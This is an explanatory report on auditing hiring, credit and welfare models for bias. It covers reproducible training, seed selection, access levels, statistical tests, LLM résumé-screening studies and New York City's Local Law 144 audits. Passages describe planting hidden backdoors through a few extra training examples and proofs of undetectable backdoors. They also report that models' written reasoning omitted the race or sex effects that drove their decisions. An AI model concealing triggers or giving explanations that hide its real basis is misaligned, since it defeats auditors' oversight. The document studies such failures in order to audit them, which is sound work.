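OPEN-1B closes some of these gaps. A replayed step has to match the original exactly, so a developer can't hide extra data within a margin of error. Even a few extra examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Most of the burden falls on the developer, who has to train in a slower, reproducible way from the start. No single auditor can replay the whole run, so Gensyn relies on many volunteers to check different steps. At about 4.7 million tokens (word fragments) per step, the run's 400 billion tokens make roughly 85,000 steps. If one step was falsified and auditors check 1,000 at random, they have about a 1 percent chance of finding it.

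An auditor with the data can afford to rerun the full training of most hiring and credit models, so none of this is necessary for them.

### What a match proves

An exact match is strong evidence that the disclosed data, code and starting conditions produced the model. Retraining can also reveal omissions that inspecting the data would not. If a lender left older records from one district out of its disclosed file, an auditor who retrains the model on that file will get a different weight for the district and discover that something is missing. A match would not show what the lender discarded before it assembled the training data, such as applications it considered incomplete.

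A match would not show that the model is fair, either. An auditor could perfectly reproduce the hiring model that learned from biased managers, and the copy would have the same impact ratio of 0.44. OPEN-1B acknowledges that auditing does not remove a model's biases, but says that it allows an auditor to be certain "which biases may be present". That claim is too strong, because an auditor who knows exactly what went into the model still has to test it to find out how it treats people.

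Starting conditions can help explain a bias once someone has found it. For example, they can show whether a model began with the same weights as the model that generated its training data, which is when subliminal learning is most likely. But even complete access may not be enough to find a bias. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, for some learning methods and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide behaviour that no efficient inspection of the model and its data will reveal.

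### Who chooses the random numbers

A developer can disclose a seed accurately and still have chosen it for its result. Similarly, an official running the US visa lottery could secretly rerun an honest draw to get different winners, and the results would have no obvious skew. The skew was obvious in 2011, when the State Department cancelled a draw because a programming error had picked about 90 percent of the winners from people who applied on the first two days of the month-long entry period.

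Kroll and colleagues observe that people face the same uncertainty when an agency selects them for a tax audit or an airport search. They may wonder whether the rule chose them or an official singled them out, and publishing the rule does not settle the question. To rule out interference, the operator has to show where the random numbers came from and that it could not choose among several draws.

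| Source of the seed | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer commits to a seed in advance | Changing the seed after seeing the result | The developer may have tried many seeds before committing |
| The verifier supplies it | The developer choosing a convenient seed | The verifier may favour someone or work with the developer |
| Both produce it together | Either party controlling the seed alone | The two may collude, or one may withdraw on seeing the result |

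An advance commitment is most useful if the developer makes it before the data exist. A lottery operator can publish a sealed seed before applications open, when nobody knows which seed would favour whom. A lender usually already has its loan records, so it can test thousands of seeds before sealing one. The protocol from Choi and colleagues has the same weakness. It derives the seed from the data and a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. The number is included so that the developer can run several experiments, but it also allows about 4.3 billion different seeds for the same data.

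If the verifier supplies the seed, the developer should first commit to the final data, code and settings. Otherwise, after receiving the seed, the developer could adjust the learning rate until the result looks good.

To produce a seed together, the developer and the auditor each pick a number and seal it. They then open both numbers and add them. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 99, and the developer picks 37 and the auditor 85. The total is 122, and they keep the last two digits, 22. If the auditor picks at random and the developer cannot see the number in advance, all 100 results are equally likely, whatever the developer picks. The same method works with more parties, and only one of them has to be honest. The parties also need a rule for anyone who refuses to open their number after seeing the others', such as treating the refusal as a failed audit.

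The seed has to control the entire data order, because a developer can change how a model treats a group by reordering the data. Ganesh and colleagues trained finished models for one more pass through the same records, ordered so that the last batches contained three low-income women for every high-income woman. The difference in error rates between men and women grew, while overall accuracy changed little. An auditor who checked only which records the developer had used would have found nothing wrong.

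Even an honestly drawn seed isn't enough if the training isn't deterministic. The gaps of 27.3 and 39.9 percentage points that Qian and colleagues found came from runs with the same seed. A developer with such a model could train it 16 times from the agreed seed, keep the best result and truthfully say that it used that seed. To prevent this, the developer has to either use deterministic training that the auditor can replay or let the auditor watch the single run whose result will be accepted.

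## Testing the trained model

An auditor who can run the finished model doesn't need to know which seed the developer used. Because of model multiplicity, data and code alone may not show whether a lender's model has an impact ratio above 0.8, but an auditor can run 2,000 real applications through the model, count the approvals and calculate the ratio. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, compares this to crash-testing a car, which doesn't require inspecting every component.

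### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column of this table applies them to a model that scores résumés.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Submit one résumé under two names and compare the scores |
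| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability behind an answer | Notice that a name lowers the probability of "yes" from 90 to 55 percent, although the answer stays the same |
| White-box | The weights and internal calculations, and the ability to train the model further | Look for the place in the model where a name affects the score |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Learn that the developer never tested applicants over 50 |

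Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Such access reveals little about how a model works, so it protects trade secrets. The same test works on a logistic regression and on a language model, and the auditor can try cases that have not come up yet. Human recruiters could pass such a test by hiding their preferences, whereas an auditor can query a model thousands of times and observe what it does. A company can still cheat by giving the auditor different answers than it gives users, but *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) shows that an auditor with private labelled data is more likely to notice.

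Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too weak for a rigorous audit. Auditors have to guess which inputs to try. A model can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning is still biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to those tests without fixing anything else. Queries also reveal little about how to repair a fault.

An auditor with the weights can search more efficiently by following the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input, towards applicants whom the model treats badly. This is harder with text, because a word cannot change by a small amount. The auditor can also look for evidence that a model lacks certain information. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell conservative from liberal users by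 the chatbot's activations, the numbers it computes while reading, that would be stronger evidence of neutrality than any list of neutral answers.

They also point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. How much this matters depends on what the auditor already knows. Suppose a lender's model is a logistic regression with 40 yes-or-no inputs, and the auditor can see exact scores. Converting the score p into log-odds turns the formula into a plain sum:

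ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

A query with every input set to 0 gives b, and switching on each of the 40 inputs alone gives its weight, so 41 queries reveal the whole model. No such shortcut exists for Rotterdam's 500 decision trees or for a language model.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than queries, but they doubt that an audit for disparate impact does, because the auditor only has to count decisions about a realistic set of applicants. This seems right for the selection rates of large groups, but less convincing for rare exceptions, such as a penalty for ten surnames. White-box access cannot guarantee that an auditor will find such exceptions either, because a model may contain the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

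Developers worry that white-box audits could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tools on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. In both cases, auditors would follow confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

Whatever access the auditor has, they observe decisions about a sample and must draw a conclusion about everyone else. Cen and Alur propose treating this as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the results would be very unlikely if it were true. Cen and Alur write the requirement the model must meet as g(f) ≤ 0, where f is the model. For the four-fifths rule, g(f) could be 0.8 minus the impact ratio. A model with a ratio of 0.75 would then have a g of 0.05 and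 fail.

The auditor can presume that the model complies or that it does not. That choice determines who bears the burden of proof and what each kind of error means.

| | Presume compliance | Presume non-compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Null hypothesis | The ratio is at least 0.8 | The ratio is below 0.8 |
| Who needs strong evidence | The auditor | The developer |
| Rejecting a true null hypothesis | Failing a compliant model | Passing a non-compliant model |
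| Keeping a false null hypothesis | Passing a non-compliant model | Failing a compliant model |
| Usual result with very little data | The model passes | The model fails |

Auditors commonly set the significance level, the risk of rejecting a true null hypothesis, at 5 percent. A common target for the test's power, the chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis, is 80 percent.

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant", but do not specify the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that a test can reject a null hypothesis but cannot confirm one. If the auditor presumes compliance, a fair tool can produce a significant result only by chance. Employers also have a reason to hand over as little data as possible, because the presumption stands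 without evidence against it, whereas a presumption of non-compliance gives them a reason to supply more.

A statistically significant gap can also be tiny. With 500,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50 and 49.5 percent differ significantly, although the impact ratio is 0.99.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a difference between two groups with selection rates p₁ and p₂. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

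n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, counting gaps in either direction, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power. For rates of 50 and 40 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | about 385 |
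| 50% and 45% | 0.9 | about 1,560 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.8 | about 6,700 |

Other methods give slightly different answers. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from a Cambridge research unit, gives 389 for the first row. According to UVA StatLab's *Proportion tests*, two statistical functions can disagree because they calculate effect size differently.

The first and last rows have the same impact ratio, but detecting it in the last row takes more than 17 times as many people. An employer that selects one applicant in 20 may therefore never have enough applicants for one job to reliably detect a ratio of 0.8. Small audits usually miss such gaps even when selection is common. With 100 people in each group and true selection rates of 50 and 40 percent, the chance of a significant result is only about 30 percent. A developer's report that such an audit "found no significant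 difference" is therefore weak evidence that the selection rates are equal.

An auditor who wants to show that the ratio is above 0.8 needs a different test, one that presumes the ratio is 0.8 or lower. If the model selects exactly half of each group, a sample of about 250 people per group gives an 80 percent chance of passing it, with a 5 percent risk of wrongly passing a model whose ratio is exactly 0.8. If the true rates are 50 and 45 percent, the auditor needs about 990 people per group, because the ratio is then 0.9, which is closer to the limit.

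An auditor who can query the model can often use fewer cases by submitting each file twice, for example with a man's name and a woman's. The two versions have the same qualifications, so differences between applicants don't add noise to the comparison. If only the man's version succeeds in 15 percent of pairs and only the woman's in 5 percent, about 155 pairs are enough to detect the 10-point gap.

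Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used pairs to test how 14 language models decide whether to call an applicant for a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, only the applicant with the white name got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The gap is 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To check whether it could be chance, they used McNemar's test, which ignores pairs that got the same answer twice:

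(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

If the names made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. Like any counterfactual test, this one does not show how real Black and white applicants fare.

### When a test finds nothing

Suppose an auditor submits 3,000 random pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and both applications in every pair get the same decision. If the model decided differently in a fraction r of such pairs, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent for r = 0.1 percent. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives this bound quickly. At that rate, a vendor that handles a million applications a year could still make up to about 1,000 decisions that would change with the applicant's sex.

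The bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. If the 3,000 files came from applicants for warehouse jobs, they give no evidence about how the program treats applicants for nursing jobs. The sample may also include nobody from a very small group. If one applicant in 5,000 has one of the ten surnames that a program penalises, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 55 percent chance of including no one with any of those surnames.

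Cen and Alur suggest choosing each query based on the previous answers, which can find more failures with the same number of queries. But the cases are then no longer a random sample, so the simple bound doesn't hold.

### Small groups and missing records

The smallest group limits what an audit can detect. Suppose an employer has 1,000 white men and 40 Black women among its applicants, and the model's true selection rates are 50 and 40 percent. The auditor has only about a 24 percent chance of detecting the gap. Adding more white men hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number of them, the auditor would need about 190 Black women to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. Pooling several years or employers enlarges the sample but, like pooling jobs, can hide a bad result in one of them.

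Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If an auditor makes ten independent comparisons between groups that the model treats alike, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of comparisons. When Gao and colleagues applied it to their 14 models, two of the racial gaps were no longer significant. The correction also makes real gaps harder to detect. With ten comparisons, detecting a gap between rates of 50 and 40 percent takes about 650 people per group instead of 385.

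Many applicants do not state their race or sex. Under the Local Law 144 rules, auditors may not infer these traits, so they must leave these applicants out of the comparison, which can distort the result. Suppose an employer selects 200 of 500 women and 250 of 500 men, so the women's selection rate is 0.8 times the men's. If 60 of the rejected women did not state their sex, the audit covers only 440 women and the ratio rises to 0.91.

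The rules allow test data, such as invented applicants, when there is too little real data. The auditor then knows each applicant's race and sex. But Cen and Alur note that the rules don't specify how to invent the applicants, and different choices can lead to very different results.

### What full access showed in Rotterdam

The reporters who examined Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model had the code, the trained model and the training records, which is more than outside auditors usually get. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe two tests they ran for all 315 inputs. One was the counterfactual test. In the other, they compared how often the model put real groups, such as men and women, in the riskiest tenth.

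The two tests could give different results. Parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times their share of the records. But when the reporters changed every record to show one child, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other traits that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the real records, but the counterfactual gap, measured by changing only sex, was almost 0.02. The reporters also built a synthetic dataset that resembled the real one. The model flagged men in it slightly more often than women, yet marking a person as female still raised the score. Someone who compared only those flagging rates would have missed the penalty for being a woman.

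Combinations of characteristics mattered as well. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished article by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, starts with a typical 30-year-old man ranked 16,815th among about 30,000 recipients. Anyone above 27,000 risked an investigation. The reporters then changed his record step by step:

| Change | Places moved up | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
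| Female instead of male | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

No single step would have moved the man from his original rank into the group at risk of investigation. An auditor who tested one characteristic at a time might have concluded that none of them had much effect on his rank.

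Because the reporters had access to more than the model, they also learned that the system turned any caseworker comment into a 1 and an empty field into a 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". An auditor who could only submit ones and zeros to the model would not have discovered this.

In 2021 a city councillor, Richard Moti, insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output". One clear gap was enough to refute that claim, and the city later accepted the overall findings. Finding no gaps would not have shown that Moti was right, because the reporters could not test every combination of 315 inputs and lacked the fraud labels needed to compare error rates.

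The records were also unrepresentative. Only 52 of the 12,707 people in them were under 27, while a representative set would have included about 880. About half of the people in the records had broken the rules, compared with about 21 percent of a random sample of the city's recipients. So a finding of equal treatment in these records might not have held for the people the city scored.

### Language models that screen résumés

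A language model's answer depends on both the applicant and how the employer words the task. Gao and colleagues gave each model only the applicant's profile and the job's firm, title, location and posting date. None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. Before the correction for multiple comparisons, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points. Most of the models tested for sex favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no measurable gap by race or sex. A gap in either direction is unequal treatment, so only the models without one passed this test.

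A model that passes a test with such a short prompt may still fail with a real one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first repeated simple tests in which they told the models not to discriminate, and found gaps in interview rates close to zero. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. With details about Meta, the gap in one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

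Small changes to the task affected whether these gaps appeared. When Karvonen and Marks asked the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering, they could no longer measure a gap. When they also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, the gap returned. For this second test they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Across all the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

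The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or sex. Neither race nor sex appeared in its written reasoning. An auditor who reads a model's explanations instead of comparing its decisions could miss the bias.

The wording of a job advert can also affect how a model rates candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports an experiment in which six small open models rated how well jobs suited candidates with identical qualifications. Adverts with words such as "competitive" lowered the ratings of women, with an effect size of 0.309 on a scale from −1 to 1. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the ratings of non-white candidates much more, with effect sizes from 0.646 to 0.758.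 The experiment stated each candidate's sex or race outright, and a follow-up found that this label was the main cause of the effects. They may therefore be weaker for real résumés, which usually only hint at sex or race.

The result also depends on what the auditor asks the model for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés. They kept the work history, education and skills the same but varied the name, pronouns and memberships, and used words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five models they tested estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent on average. The models' job recommendations differed much less, tilting only slightly towards management jobs for men. An auditor who looked only at the recommendations could have missed most of the problem.

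Some of the salary gap came from the descriptive words. In a smaller experiment, Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same words, so that only the name, title and pronouns indicated sex. The male version still got a higher estimate from three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four acting as a senior HR expert. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The rest still puts women at a disadvantage if women and men describe the same work differently, though a developer could argue that it is a response to what the résumé contains.

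These experiments partly support both sides of the dispute over access. The researchers found the gaps with queries alone, as Cen and Alur would expect, and Gao and colleagues could give the same test to 14 very different models. But a model could look unbiased under one prompt and biased under another, the kind of misleading result Casper and colleagues warn about. To learn much about a particular employer's system, an auditor has to use that employer's prompt, job adverts and selection rules, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

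### Proposed remedies

Kitahara and Yamaguchi propose that, before publishing an advert, an employer should scan the text for words associated with biased ratings, run the model on candidates who differ only in a protected trait, and flag any impact ratio below 0.8. The check requires only black-box access, but it covers only the traits and candidates the employer thinks to test.

Karvonen and Marks instead changed the models' internal calculations, which requires white-box access. They averaged a model's activations for texts about men and for texts about women, and used the difference to find a direction u that separates the two. They then edited every activation v as the model read a résumé:

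v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here u is a direction of length 1, v · u is the activation's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the two averages. If women average 2 and men average 6, then b is 4, and the edit moves every résumé's activation to 4 along u. They did the same for race.

In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to under 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using different texts. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

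The edit removes only the information that lies along the chosen directions, so a model could still infer race or sex from other patterns in its activations. It also does nothing about age, disability or other traits for which nobody has found a direction. An employer that uses the edit would be running a modified model, so auditing the original would not be enough.

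## Judging an independent audit

Few applicants or regulators can run such tests themselves. They have to rely on a report by someone who did, and often the company whose model is in question hired that person. An auditor counts as independent if they come from outside the organisation that built or uses the system. That organisation may still have chosen the auditor, paid the fee and supplied the data. How much a pass is worth depends on the answers to seven questions:

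| Question | A pass means more if | A pass means less if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose and paid the auditor? | A regulator did | The developer did, and can hire someone else next year |
| Against what criterion? | Someone fixed the measure and the pass mark in advance | The auditor chose them after seeing the results |
| With what access? | The auditor could run the model | The auditor saw only a spreadsheet of past results |
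| On whose data? | The data come from this employer's applicants | The data come from other employers, or the applicants are invented |
| For which version and use? | The version, cut-off and job match current use | The report does not name them |
| Who could veto publication? | Nobody | The client, who may have commissioned other audits too |
| What happens after a failure? | The company must fix the model or stop using it | Nothing |

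Most of the evidence on how independent audits work in practice comes from New York City, where employers have had to publish audits of their hiring tools since July 2023.

### What New York City requires

Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

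If the tool selects people, the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The summary must state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

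The scoring rate can hide a large gap in interview rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women's interview rate is a third of men's.

Auditors may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In an example the city published with its rules, a tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women. Their impact ratio, 0.789, is the only one below 0.8 in the example, and an auditor could omit it because they are only 0.7 percent of the applicants. The exception is reasonable because selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

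The law sets no pass mark, so an auditor who reports that a tool "passed" is applying their own standard. The law also does not cover age or disability. According to the city's guidance, the law does not require employers to take any specific action if an audit suggests disparate impact, although other discrimination laws still apply. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find, which employers and vendors had posted in 44 reports by early November 2024. One auditor declared that tools passed even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

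### Independence and access

The city's rules disqualify an auditor who helped to build, distribute or use the tool. They also disqualify anyone who, during the audit, has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, or a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor may choose and pay the auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved ones. Three firms (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. A firm chosen and paid by its clients has a reason to keep them happy. That does not show that any of the three firms skewed a result, but a reader cannot rule it out from the report alone.

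Auditors can do the required calculations from a table that lists each applicant's group and result, without running the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that most employers lease their tools from vendors, and that neither they nor the auditors they hire typically have direct access to the vendor's training data or systems. An audit based only on such a table can reveal a gap between groups in past decisions, but it cannot establish whether the tool would treat two applicants differently if they differed only in their group. Its figures also depend on the client's table being accurate and complete.

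### Whose applicants are in the figures

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning data that employers collected while using the tool. The data may come from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on an audit of the pooled data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at one company, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's was 0.5. Among the other employers' 4,900 male and 4,900 female applicants, it selected 50 percent of the men and 48 percent of the women. The pooled ratio is 0.95, and the first company is allowed to post it. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens,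 Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling would be a plausible and lawful explanation, but an applicant to JetBlue would still not know how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

About 16 percent of the reports relied on test data, which the rules allow only when historical data are too scarce. Some of these audits used applicant scores produced by a random number generator. Such scores can't be used to evaluate the tool, because the groups will come out roughly equal whatever the tool does. In another audit, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

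The city's guidance ties its ban on inferring applicants' race or sex to the requirement for historical data. A guess made afterwards is not data collected during the tool's use. Another argument for the ban is that wrong guesses mix the groups together and make the gap between them look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have selection rates of 50 and 40 percent, and software guesses each person's group correctly 80 percent of the time. The measured rates would be 48 and 42 percent, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.8 to 0.875.

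The ban has a cost, however. In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than it was known for. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter. For a group with a known number of applicants and selections, and x people whose group is unknown, the true selection rate must lie between

selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

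In the city's own example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, a selection rate 0.84 times that of white applicants. Another 250 people were of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all, though neither case is likely. If Black applicants instead made up the same share of the unknown group as of everyone else, about 15 percent or 38 people, and the tool rejected all 38, the ratio would be 0.77.

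In the extreme case, 70 percent of the published ratios that allowed this calculation could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption, 28 percent could be. These are worst cases, and the true ratios may be close to the published ones. Still, a reader should check the number of unknown applicants before looking at any ratio.

The reports also left out much of what readers need to match an audit to a tool in use. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62 percent of the audits. In 86 percent, they could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. They tried to compare audits from 2023 and 2024, but without version numbers it was hard to tell whether a different ratio meant the tool had changed. An audit also stays valid for a year under the law, during which the vendor may replace the model.

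### Audits that nobody sees

In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues ran the first large study of compliance. They had 155 students search for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Eighteen employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Most of the employers were chosen because they had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to employers in general.

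The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same tool and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers who answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Without a report, an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has nothing to report, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

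Some employers apparently had audits and kept them private. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market have impact ratios below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. One employer had removed its report before the study began, and an archived copy had ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have had an innocent reason for removing it, such as no longer using the tool in the city.

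Companies have a financial incentive not to publish their audit results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a discrimination suit that costs the company far more.

Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. Much of the difference between this and the earlier figure comes from what each study counted. If 3 percent of all ratios are below 0.8, and each audit reports 20 independent ratios, about 46 percent of audits will include at least one below 0.8. So some employers do publish unflattering results, but nobody knows how many withheld theirs.

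A client who can veto publication can make a published pass less reliable by repeating the audit until the tool passes. Suppose 60 of 100 tools meet a standard, and auditors judge each tool correctly 90 percent of the time. If each tool is audited once, 54 good tools and 4 bad ones pass, so a pass is right 93 percent of the time, whether or not developers publish the failures. If every developer instead commissions up to three audits with unrelated errors and publishes the best result, nearly all the good tools pass, but so do about 11 of the 40 bad ones, and a pass is right only 85 percent of the time.

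A client may be able to get a favorable result without hiring a second auditor. The city lets employers limit an audit's data to one region or period if they explain why, so a client could look for a period with a good ratio and publish only that result. Some researchers call this kind of selection "discrimination-hacking".

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. One caller was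 told to complain to the employer.

The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which performs audits under the law. When the department judged the 32 companies, it did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although both were available.

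The 17 findings are potential violations, because nobody has fully investigated them. But the comparison may understate the problem. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so neither review could have found an employer that used a tool without publishing an audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller found. Timko and Schmidt add that it may still review some of them. The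 low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most test calls were misrouted and few applicants can tell that a tool has screened them.

The department may be changing its approach. The law firm WilmerHale's client note *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement under Sam Levine, who became commissioner this year, and cites increased funding and staff. With more staff, the department would have less reason to wait for complaints about hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

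### The case for commissioned audits

A developer that hires its own auditor can provide the weights, the training data and its engineers' time under a contract that protects its secrets, as pymetrics did when it let outside auditors read its code. Outsiders rarely get such access. The reporters who investigated Rotterdam's fraud model obtained the training records only because the city released them by mistake. Regular commissions also let auditors build expertise that a newsroom or a small regulator may lack.

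An auditor can also test a model before release. If the audit finds an impact ratio of 0.7, the developer can fix the model before it rejects anyone. Outside researchers usually have to wait until the system is in use. Confidentiality can help too, because a developer that expects every bad result to end up in court may prefer not to test. Wright and colleagues describe the same incentive for employers to stay ignorant.

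Critics reply that companies can use such audits for "audit-washing", presenting a narrow or weak examination as proof that a system is fair. Some published New York audits fit this description. One relied entirely on test data and showed every result on a dashboard in green, meaning "clear". Another vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version apparently did not state how many applicants were in each group.

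Both sides have a point, because they are describing audits with different purposes. A private audit can work very well for helping a developer find faults but do little to convince anyone else. A developer that also wants to convince outsiders could announce the auditor, the standard and the publication date before the work begins, so that they would notice if no report appeared.

### Proposed remedies

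One proposal is for a regulator to assign auditors, so that companies cannot choose lenient ones. The best evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the effect came from assignment alone. Rechecking would also be harder for a hiring model than for a plant's emissions, unless the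 regulator kept a copy of the model and the data.

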